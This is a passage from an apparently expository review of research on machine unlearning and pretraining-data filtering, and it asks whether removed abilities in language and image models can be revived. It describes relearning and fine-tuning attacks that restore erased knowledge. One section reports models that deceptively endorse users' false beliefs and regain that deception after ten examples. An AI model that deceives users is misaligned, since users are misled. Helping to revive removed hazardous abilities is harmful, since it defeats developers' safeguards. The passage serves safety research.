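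Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same score, so they looked successful by this measure. The researchers then trained the unlearned networks for ten more passes on only the retained pictures. With three of the methods, accuracy on the 500 forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The retrained network's accuracy stayed the same, which shows that the retained pictures could not have taught the unlearned networks to recognize the forgotten ones so well.

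Siddiqui and colleagues also found a way to predict which methods would fail. Methods that moved the weights only a short distance from the original network were the easiest to reverse. With these methods, any network whose weights lay on the straight line between the original and the unlearned network still worked well, but on the line between the original and the retrained network, performance collapsed partway along.

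They therefore tried to move the weights away from their original values. One version added random noise to every weight, then repaired the network by training it on the retained pictures. Another rewarded distance from the original weights during unlearning. Both were much harder to reverse than earlier methods, but the most resistant networks also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

Rescaling a language model's queries and keys moves its weights a long way but can make relearning faster, so distance itself cannot be what slows relearning. Unlike this rescaling, noise damages what the network has learned.

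### The same outputs from different starting points

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what would happen if an unlearned model's outputs matched those of a never-trained model perfectly. They used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. For each token, the loss is

KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

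where p is the probability the teacher gives to a possible next token, q is the probability the student gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero only when the two agree completely.

The researchers needed to control the models' training from the start, so they trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an identical one on the English alone. The goal was to unlearn Korean, so the English-only model, which they call the oracle, was the ideal result. In a second setting, a model with 300 million weights learned all four operations of arithmetic, and its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

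Lee and colleagues then trained two students to copy each oracle. One started from the weights of the model that had learned everything, and the other from random weights. Both students' loss fell almost to zero, so they behaved almost exactly like the oracle on the data used for the comparison.

To measure relearning, they fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, tried ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001, and kept the attacker's best result at every point. The student that started from the fully trained model recovered quickly, while the student that started from random weights recovered about as slowly as the oracle. This pattern held at every learning rate and in both settings.

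So a developer could match the outputs of a never-trained model almost perfectly and still have a model that relearns fast. The two-weight example in the previous section shows that this is possible in principle, and this experiment shows it in working language models. The experiment also separates revival from new learning more cleanly than the others do. All three models received the same data with the answers included and differed only in what their weights had held beforehand, so any advantage the first student had must have come from that difference.

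### Distilling an unlearned model

In practice there is no oracle to copy, since building one would require retraining without the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model instead. Such a model can still contain the unwanted ability, but a student that starts from random weights learns only from that model's outputs, which no longer show the ability.

Three methods produced the teachers: gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. Results depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and got only 1.3% of multiplications and divisions right. The RMU teacher scored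 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, and its student resisted relearning less well.

This method needs very little labelled data. The developer has to identify only enough unwanted text to unlearn the teacher, and can then distil on everything else without sorting it. In these experiments, that text was less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. However, the method takes much more compute than unlearning alone. Unlearning Korean with MaxEnt took 100 steps, but distilling the result into a fresh student took about as many updates as pretraining.

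To reduce the cost, the researchers developed UNDO, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". The student does not start from random weights, but from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is a set of random weights of the kind used to initialise a new network, β scales this noise, and α sets the amount of damage. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it is an entirely new network. In most experiments β was 0.1. If α is 0.6, a weight in the unlearned model is 0.5, and the random value is 0.3, the student's weight starts at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.22. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, and shrinking alone (β = 0) can also be effective.

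The damaged copy then learns from the unlearned model until it has regained 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. Lee and colleagues scored resilience on a scale where 0 means no better than the unlearned model and 1 means as good as the oracle. For Korean, the score rose roughly in line with the computing used, and even α = 0.2 made a visible difference. For arithmetic, the score barely changed below α = 0.55, then rose steeply. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle with 60 to 80% of the computing needed for retraining.

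That saves some money compared with retraining, but it is still a very large bill for a method meant to avoid retraining. The test on a real pretrained model shows how much the cost matters. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP measures. They used about 300 million tokens for the distillation, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's pretraining. With so little data, only light damage was repairable, as the model's scores on MMLU (where guessing gives 25%) make plain:

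| Damage (α) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

They therefore settled on α = 0.25. The resulting models were more resilient than the unlearned models they came from, under attacks that varied the data, the format and the learning rate, and in some cases perturbed the weights first. But given their loss in general ability, they were not clearly better than models produced by other methods designed to resist relearning. In the small models, repairing the damage at α = 0.6 had taken 20 to 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the researchers used. They expect a company with the original data and enough computing power could do this, but they have not shown that UNDO works at that scale.

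Lee has since argued that robust removal always requires this kind of damage, because ordinary unlearning changes the weights too little to break up the structure behind an ability. In Lee's view, the developer must also repair the model and check that the unwanted ability is still slow to return. Lee suspects, but has not proved, that no method can robustly unlearn an ability with little compute once a model has finished training. The noise experiments on image classifiers fit Lee's view. The random birthdays may be an exception, because two ordinary methods apparently removed them without much harm to the model. But the model had learned those birthdays late, through fine-tuning, and pretraining may embed knowledge much more deeply.

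### How much of premise 2 survives

For the methods in these experiments, premise 2 is mostly wrong about how recovery happens. When a name returns after training on text that never contains it, the model is reviving a suppressed ability rather than learning a new task. Revival is easier for the attacker than learning would be, but these fast recoveries are not evidence that perfect resilience is impossible. They are failures of gradient ascent, RMU and similar methods, and Lee and colleagues avoided at least some of them in their student models by using a different procedure.

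Unlike these failures, the impossibility argument concerns a model that really lacks the ability. The only such models here are the retrained classifiers, the oracles and the students with a random start. The language models among them relearned slowly, but they are not a fair test of Li and colleagues' argument, which is about a model with broad pretraining that already knows nearly everything the unsafe task requires. The largest of these language models had 300 million weights, none saw more than about two billion tokens in pretraining, and one of the tasks was to learn an entire language from some eight million tokens. A diffusion model that can draw people, skin and beds in any style has much less left to learn about explicit pictures than an English-only model has to learn about Korean.

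## What pretrained models can learn from a few examples

Broad pretraining leaves a model with less to learn about a new task. According to premise 3, a few examples are then enough, but how far this is true depends on what the model has to learn from them.

### Why pretraining makes later learning cheap

A network that starts with random weights has to learn everything about a task from the task's own data. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, it would have to learn from the reviews alone that "not" reverses a meaning and that "dull" resembles "tedious". A pretrained model already has features that capture this, because they help predict the next word in almost any text. During fine-tuning, it mostly has to learn which of these features matter for the task.

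Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how small a change this can be. They kept a pretrained model's weights at their starting values θ₀ and trained only a short list of d numbers, v, which a fixed random projection P spreads over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

With d = 200, training can move the model in only 200 directions out of hundreds of millions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which this restricted training reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, for example, restricted training has to reach 76.5%.

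RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, needed 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences mean the same and 774 to do this for pairs of questions. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 and 8,030. These counts include one scaling factor per layer. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a small RoBERTa and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 updates. It kept falling, although the pretraining data included none of the tasks.

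A small change may still be learned from many examples. The researchers found those few hundred numbers using about 3,700 training examples for the sentence task and about 363,000 for the question task. Intrinsic dimension therefore supports premise 3 only indirectly, although it explains why fine-tuning needs little memory and generalises well.

Later experiments needed even smaller changes. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close as much as half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and raised its accuracy on mathematical word problems from 76% to 91%. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its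 own solutions and training rewards the correct ones. Training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions raised accuracy to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that rewards work better because they carry little information but nearly all of it is relevant, while worked solutions make the model absorb many irrelevant details.

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, which is hardly enough to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because another table in the same paper lists the model's score on this test as 88.2% before the training, and Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems.

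### Pretraining as a substitute for data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, counted in examples instead. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. They then worked out how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one of the same size. While Python was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

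D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the extra Python that pretraining replaces, D_F is the Python used for fine-tuning (both in characters), and N is the number of weights, leaving out the embeddings. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

so pretraining stretches the Python about 475 times. The fit is rough, because the measured losses for this same case put the figure at about 1,000.

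By this formula, a model with ten times the weights gains 2.4 times as much from pretraining. Closely related pretraining data also help. When half the pretraining data were code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which raises the multiplier in the example from 475 to about 1,800. A developer who removes one subject from a model but keeps all the related subjects gives an attacker a similar advantage.

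Hernandez and colleagues also extended the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They estimated that if the model were given a single character of Python, its pretraining on text would be worth 370 million characters of Python. A 300-character example would multiply that by 2.8. They call this estimate speculative because it goes far beyond the models and datasets they tested and treats text in a prompt as fine-tuning data.

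Pretraining helps less as data become more plentiful. With enough Python data, the smallest pretrained models performed worse than models trained from scratch, possibly because pretraining had made their weights too hard to change. Pretraining helps most when data are scarce, as when an attacker has only a few examples.

Later studies found similar patterns in other fields. For image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that performance on a new task depends most on the amount of pretraining data, then on model size, and comparatively little on the amount of fine-tuning data. In text search, *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) estimates that using fine-tuning compute for a larger pretrained model is about 1.46 times as efficient as using it for more examples.

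There may still be a limit to what pretraining can replace. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula to an open model with 2.8 billion weights. The part of the loss that more data can reduce is

(A · p^−a + G) · f^−b

where p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and A, G, a and b are constants. However large p becomes, the "transfer gap" G remains, and only data from the task itself can reduce what is left. Nobody has derived this formula from theory, and another might fit better, but it allows for tasks so far from the pretraining data that a few examples will never be enough.

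### New subjects for an image model

DreamBooth, one of the two methods that Li and colleagues cite for premise 3, teaches an image model to draw a particular subject, such as somebody's dog. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) explains that the user pairs about three to five pictures of the subject with a prompt such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare word. The rare word has little meaning for the model beforehand, so it can become the dog's name. The word "dog" connects the new subject to what the model already knows about drawing dogs, including how they look from behind or lying down.

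Training on so few pictures could make every dog look like this one. DreamBooth therefore adds a second term to the loss:

loss = E_subject + λ · E_class

Both terms are the usual squared error in predicting noise. E_subject measures it on the user's pictures with the rare word in the prompt, E_class measures it on pictures of other dogs with the prompt "a photo of a dog", and λ sets the balance between the two. Custom Diffusion, the other method that Li and colleagues cite, changes fewer weights and can teach the model several concepts at once.

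*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tried DreamBooth on concepts that two other methods, ESD and UCE, had erased from Stable Diffusion v1.4. DreamBooth ran for 500 steps on a small set of example pictures. ESD fine-tunes the model to steer away from a concept, while UCE directly edits the weights that connect words to images. The erased concepts were ten kinds of object, including churches, chain saws and golf balls, and the styles of five painters. For the objects, Liu and Zhang counted how often an image classifier recognised the object in the model's pictures.

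| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% |

Results varied widely between objects. For the UCE models, chain saws rose from 0% to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.3%, but golf balls fell from 68.5% to 15%. For the ESD models, an attack that ran ESD's training in reverse worked better than DreamBooth, bringing the average to 76.7%.

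Liu and Zhang timed both attacks on a single consumer graphics card, and each took less than seven minutes. But the timed attacks targeted cassette players, which the original model drew recognisably only 6.8% of the time, so there was little to restore.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erasure methods merely suppressed the concepts. DreamBooth can't establish this by itself, because people use it to teach models subjects they have never seen. A model that had lost the concept of churches might learn it again from the pictures, and Liu and Zhang didn't compare their results with those of a model never trained on the concepts. The results for painting styles suggest that the models did learn something new. On a measure of how well pictures match a description of the style, the ESD models averaged 0.093 after erasure and 0.666 after DreamBooth, about three times the original model's 0.219.

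An attacker doesn't need to know which of the two happened. Liu and Zhang point to a possible paradox, which is that personalisation tools can restore the concepts that erasure removes. Those tools are also a major reason people download image models, so premise 3 looks secure for single objects and styles.

### Learning from the prompt

Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few customer letters, each labelled with one of a company's own categories, a capable model will usually label the next letter correctly. In-context learning strengthens premise 3, which looked weaker for language models because most users never fine-tune them. But those users still expect a model to follow unfamiliar instructions and examples, and removing that ability would ruin the product.

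Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that in-context learning undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model can do. They imagine a model that has learned six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Even if the developer makes the model unlearn tigers perfectly, it still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", so a user can describe a big striped cat and ask about that. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and then the model could no longer recognise zebras.

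In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the forbidden questions. An attacker looks for a prompt with which

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

A never-trained model is just as exposed, since it also has the features and can use the description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. A provider who runs the model can do this, but people who download the weights can leave the filters out. Relearning time doesn't capture this attack, because it counts training updates and the attacker makes none.

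The user in this example has to know what a tiger is. Somebody looking for a dangerous procedure usually can't describe it, which was also an objection to premise 2. But a model can sometimes derive a removed fact C on its own from retained facts A and B. A model that has unlearned Mozart's age at death can calculate it if it still knows that he was born in January 1756 and died in December 1791. Shumailov and colleagues note that it is hard to foresee what a model could infer from harmless knowledge. The better a model reasons, the more of its knowledge a developer would have to remove to stop it from deriving C.

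*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such derivations succeed. They can't succeed for every fact, since a model can't deduce Mozart's year of birth without any evidence about it.

### Relearning to deceive

Sometimes the goal of unlearning is to remove a tendency while keeping all the knowledge involved. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) worked with two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both often answered a plain question correctly but endorsed a wrong answer when the user believed it and their instructions told them to agree with the user. Tang and Khanna wanted to remove this deference without removing the facts.

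The researchers collected questions on which a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure. They then trained it to give the same answer and reasoning under pressure as it had given without pressure. For a hardened version, they simulated a relearning attack during training and adjusted the model to stay honest after the attack.

To test relearning, they fine-tuned the models on examples of deceptive answers, one example per step. They then measured how often the models endorsed a false claim on questions used in neither unlearning nor relearning. Before unlearning, the rate was 71.1% for QwQ and 63.1% for the DeepSeek model.

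| Model | Unlearning | No relearning | After 10 examples | After 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | ordinary | 1.1% | 65.2% | 85.7% |
| QwQ | hardened | 3.3% | 4.0% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek | ordinary | 4.9% | 82.5% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek | hardened | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.3% |

Ten examples therefore undid ordinary unlearning. Relearning was almost as fast in a variant where the model's reasoning first acknowledged the pressure and then declined to give in. The hardened models withstood ten examples, but QwQ had reverted completely by twenty-five, and deception in the DeepSeek model reached 67% after fifty. At three times the learning rate the hardened models had trained against, ten examples brought deception back to 72.9% in QwQ and 49.5% in the DeepSeek model.

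These examples came from the forget set, but the attacker doesn't need that set. Ten examples based on entirely different questions restored deception to 78.8% and 80.6% in the ordinary unlearned models, while a hundred steps of fine-tuning on honest answers left the rates at 2.2% and 5.8%.

Tang and Khanna also gave the same ten examples to the original models and looked only at questions on which those models had resisted the pressure. With the examples, QwQ gave in on 44% of these questions and the DeepSeek model on 31%. Deception thus returned to the unlearned models more readily than the examples produced it where it had been absent, which points to revival. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because these may have been the questions on which the models were hardest to sway. The unlearned models' internal activations also suggest suppression. The pressure still affected their early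 layers, and a shift in the late layers seemed to cancel its effect.

Hardening made the models less useful. The hardened models followed harmless instructions from the operator less often than ordinary models unlearned on the same data: 70.6% against 89.4% for QwQ, and 45.0% against 64.2% for the DeepSeek model. The ordinary models in this comparison did not resist ten examples from new questions, so the hardened models' resistance came from the hardening and not from the choice of data.

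Better unlearning might remove the late-layer shift as a weak point, but it couldn't remove the abilities that deception requires, because an honest model needs them too. It has to know the truth, and it has to recognise users' false beliefs in order to correct them. A model with both abilities needs only a preference for agreeing with users to become deceptive again, and all ten examples demonstrate that preference.

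### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability that the model mostly has and only needs to learn to use, or it can teach an ability by giving examples that supply what the model lacks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the difference by how much information a model takes from its training examples.

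Their measure starts from the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. With logarithms to base 2, this loss is the number of bits the model would need to encode the right answer, so it shows how surprising the answer was. Excess description length, or EDL, adds up these losses and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

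Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Three simplified cases with yes-or-no questions show how it works:

- *Elicitation.* The model can already apply the right rule but doesn't know that the task calls for it. The first answer costs 1 bit and settles the matter, so the next nine cost nothing. The final test loss is 0, and the EDL is 1 − 10 × 0 = 1 bit.
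- *Teaching.* The model has to build up a skill over 1,000 examples, while its loss falls evenly from 1 bit to 0. The losses add up to about 500 bits, and so does the EDL.
- *Random answers.* A coin toss decides each of ten answers. Each costs 1 bit, and so does every new question afterwards, however well the model memorises the ten. The EDL is 10 − 10 × 1 = 0.

A single example can achieve a lot in the first case because the model is selecting among things it can already do. If a model knows 16 possible rules and they all give different answers to the same question, one answered example identifies the right rule. Donoway and colleagues compare the opposite case to the coupon collector's problem, in which somebody draws coupons at random until the set is complete. If a task consists of 100 separate pieces of knowledge and each training example covers a random one, it takes about 519 examples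 on average to cover them all.

These are idealised models, and EDL depends on the training method as well as the task. *Bits That Count* measures EDL in real language models on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large share of the model's best performance.

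This weakens much of the evidence for premise 3. When a pretrained model masters a task after a few examples, or after a change of 26 bytes, it has probably learned little that is new. It learns a task quickly when it already has the skills that make up the task. To judge whether a few examples will restore a removed ability, a developer should therefore ask how much the model would have to learn from them.

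### What different targets require

Li and colleagues' argument is strongest for *a tendency built from retained abilities*, such as deceiving, flattering or ignoring safety instructions. The examples only have to show the model which abilities to use, and ten can be enough. Removing those abilities would make the model much less useful. Premise 4 is also hard to deny here, because a model that can learn a new tone or policy from a few examples can presumably learn a bad one in the same way. Tang and Khanna's hardened models were an exception, but only for between ten and fifty examples.

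*A visual concept* requires more teaching, but a picture carries a lot of information and shows the model exactly what to produce. The model also keeps nearly everything that surrounds the concept. Li and colleagues had this case in mind, and the argument remains strong. However, the DreamBooth results are for single objects and styles. Explicit imagery is a much broader category, and a model that had really lost it might need many more pictures to reproduce its full variety.

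For *a skill*, the number of examples depends on how much the skill overlaps with what the model has kept. Python is fairly easy for a model that knows other programming languages, while Lee and colleagues' English-only model learned Korean slowly. Their models that had lost multiplication but could still add might have used addition as a shortcut, since 7 × 8 is seven eights added together, but they may have been too small to do so. A skill with many separate parts, such as a language with its vocabulary, also requires examples that cover those parts, so "a few examples" can mean millions of words.

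The argument fails for independent facts. Suppose a model has lost 1,000 arbitrary facts, each equally likely to be any of four options. Each answer holds 2 bits of information, so the whole set holds 2,000. Ten examples supply 20 bits, all about those ten facts, so the other 990 remain unknown however well the model learns. This is why Deeb and Roger could treat the return of held-out facts as a sign that the model had never lost them.

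Most dangerous subjects combine several of these. Some of what an expert in chemistry or computer security knows follows from general principles, some is practised skill, and some consists of details that nobody could guess, such as which of several plausible settings works. A capable model may work out the first kind for itself and recover some of the second from a modest number of examples. But if the details are truly absent from the weights, because unlearning removed them or the developer filtered them out before pretraining, the attacker has to find every one of them elsewhere.

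## Models that never learned the unwanted material

An attacker cannot revive an ability that a model never had, so the speed at which a never-trained model acquires the unwanted behaviour measures only new learning. This makes such models the cleanest test of the few-shot argument. If Li and colleagues are right, a model with broad pretraining will learn the missing material quickly even if its weights hold no trace of it. Lee and colleagues' English-only models were too small and knew too little to settle the question. A better test needs a general-purpose model whose developer left a single subject out of the training data.

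### Filtering one subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several such language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They left out the kind of biology that WMDP tests, which stands in for knowledge about biological weapons.

Their main dataset held about 410 million documents, too many for people to read, so they sorted it with software in up to two stages. The first stage flagged any document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model had picked candidate terms from papers in WMDP's forget set for biology, and the researchers kept only those that were reasonably specific to those papers. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents judged whether a flagged document really dealt with the unwanted subject. For example, the classifier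 could clear a health leaflet that contained two of the terms.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every suspect document, or 8.4% of the main pretraining data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage. The weak filter removed the same documents from the main data but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 5.0% of the data. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some documents twice.

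O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix WMDP's biology test, on which a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. Three other language models all guessed 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, so the researchers dropped those questions. In a second version of the test, the model rated each possible answer separately, without seeing the list of options. Guessing gives about 25% in both versions.

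| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The last column averages four tests of academic knowledge, reading and common sense. Filtering hardly changed this average, and the weak filter's apparent gain came almost entirely from one reading test. With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. To test whether they scored low because filtering had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice with such questions on other subjects. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

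Even the unfiltered model had fairly modest knowledge, so the experiment measures the loss and recovery of only that much. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size, scored 46% with the options hidden.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through WMDP's forget set of 24,453 papers, which took 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The set includes the papers that the WMDP questions come from, so the attack taught the models relevant material directly. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

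For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, it is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal activations when the input touches the unwanted subject. Before any attack, it lowered scores more than filtering did when the answer options were visible, and less when they were hidden. But fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was harmless Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on those articles did not change the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstands more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training.

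For this kind of knowledge, then, a few examples are far from enough. That fits the calculation for independent facts in the previous section.

The result is weaker evidence of how long an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could easily run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. When they attacked with the documents their filter had rated most suspect, the models learned less than they did from the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The main attack also used only one learning rate, 0.00002. Rosati and colleagues have since shown that rescaling the models' queries and keys can erase the advantage of filtering.

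In a University of Oxford press release, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with further training. That claim is too strong, because further training did raise the model's scores.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use unwanted material supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, each meant to be hard for a layperson without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but none of the tested defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

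How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. In 2025, O'Brien thought it added little, since someone who could find the right paper could also read it. O'Brien (2026) calls that view a mistake, because models now carry out long pieces of work for people who already know the subject. O'Brien also worries that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic, and now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models.

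### Suppression during pretraining

How quickly a filtered model learns the missing subject depends on the rest of its training. O'Brien and colleagues tried to slow this learning further by mixing false biology into the final stage of training, hoping it would interfere with learning accurate biology. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, which they applied throughout pretraining instead of afterwards. They targeted medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Even small models can learn a measurable amount of medicine, and it borders on biology, which the models were supposed to keep.

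They trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages. First, a classifier ranked the pages by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the text was gone. Then they trained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step on the most medical of the removed pages, in the direction that makes the text less probable:

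new θ = θ + c · η · ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss on the medical pages, η is the current learning rate, and c sets the strength of suppression. The value of c was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that gradient ascent does less harm during training than in a finished model because ordinary training keeps reinforcing useful predictions between the suppression steps. Six objectives more complex than gradient ascent all gave a worse balance between resistance and general ability.

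The researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They tried several learning rates and kept the one that got there fastest. The table shows how many millions of tokens each attack needed. For the RMU column, they applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

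| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. Suppression raised the loss on general text by no more than 0.04 compared with unfiltered training. In the largest model, it raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone, and raised the loss for medical questions by 4.09.

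Stronger suppression increased resistance to relearning up to a point, after which it mainly damaged general ability. For the same increase in general loss, larger models resisted for longer. Suppression that started 60% of the way through pretraining was harder to undo than suppression from the beginning, but in the 521-million-weight model it also did more harm to performance on biology.

It is unclear why suppression slows relearning. Suppression gives the attack further to go by raising the starting loss. Before fine-tuning, the largest suppressed model's loss on PubMed text was 8.04 higher than the unfiltered model's, which makes the actual next token about 3,000 times less probable on average. But a high starting loss is a poor guide to resistance. In one experiment, Glarou and Jaggi let the ordinary and suppression steps share the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. The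 starting loss on medical text was then about three times as far above the unfiltered model's, yet relearning was faster, and the damage to biology was enormous.

### How much medicine the models relearned

Two million tokens is only about 50 of Glarou and Jaggi's training steps, and 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. Filtering alone resisted relearning for two or three steps. This appears at first to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models had not caught up with unfiltered ones after 300 million tokens.

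The two experiments differ in size, data and optimiser, but their results probably differ mainly because they measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical prose, which a model can get better at by learning how medical papers are written. When the filtered model with 521 million weights matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text, its loss on correct answers to medical questions was still 1.54 higher. The difference had been 1.37 before the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had not helped it with these questions.

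The suppressed model of the same size was still 2.32 worse on medical questions when it reached the PubMed target. The researchers then continued the attack on their two largest models, using up to 16 million tokens for the largest. The suppressed models remained worse at medical questions than the filtered ones throughout, but by the end they were no worse than models trained with a finer kind of filtering that hides individual medical words inside documents. Relearning time depends heavily on whether the attacker wants fluent medical text or correct medical answers.

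### More resilient than a never-trained model

For privacy, the never-trained model is a sensible ideal for unlearning, since the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen somebody's data. But a developer who fears misuse has no reason to settle for that result. A never-trained model shows how fast the subject can be learned when nobody has tried to prevent it, so it works better as a baseline than as an upper limit. Filtering alone is that baseline in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, and with suppression the largest model's relearning time was 20 times as long.

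This counts against premise 4, that nobody can withhold few-shot learning for the unsafe task alone. But as with SOPHON, the evidence is incomplete. Glarou and Jaggi measured what the suppressed models still knew, not how quickly they could learn harmless new subjects. Their attacks also started from the released weights, without rescaling them first. In Rosati and colleagues' experiment, the unlearned BERT-Tiny model also relearned more slowly than its never-trained copy until the attacker rescaled its weights. The result also does not show that the largest model would have kept its lead with a different hazardous subject or at a hundred times the size.

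### Errors and the cost of starting again

No filter perfectly separates unwanted documents from harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a test that included ordinary web pages, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Glarou and Jaggi's 20% cut removed 99% of medical pages, but fewer than half of the removed pages were medical. At the classifier's most balanced setting, 15% of the medical pages would have stayed in. A developer therefore has to choose between leaving some of the subject in the data and discarding a lot of harmless material.

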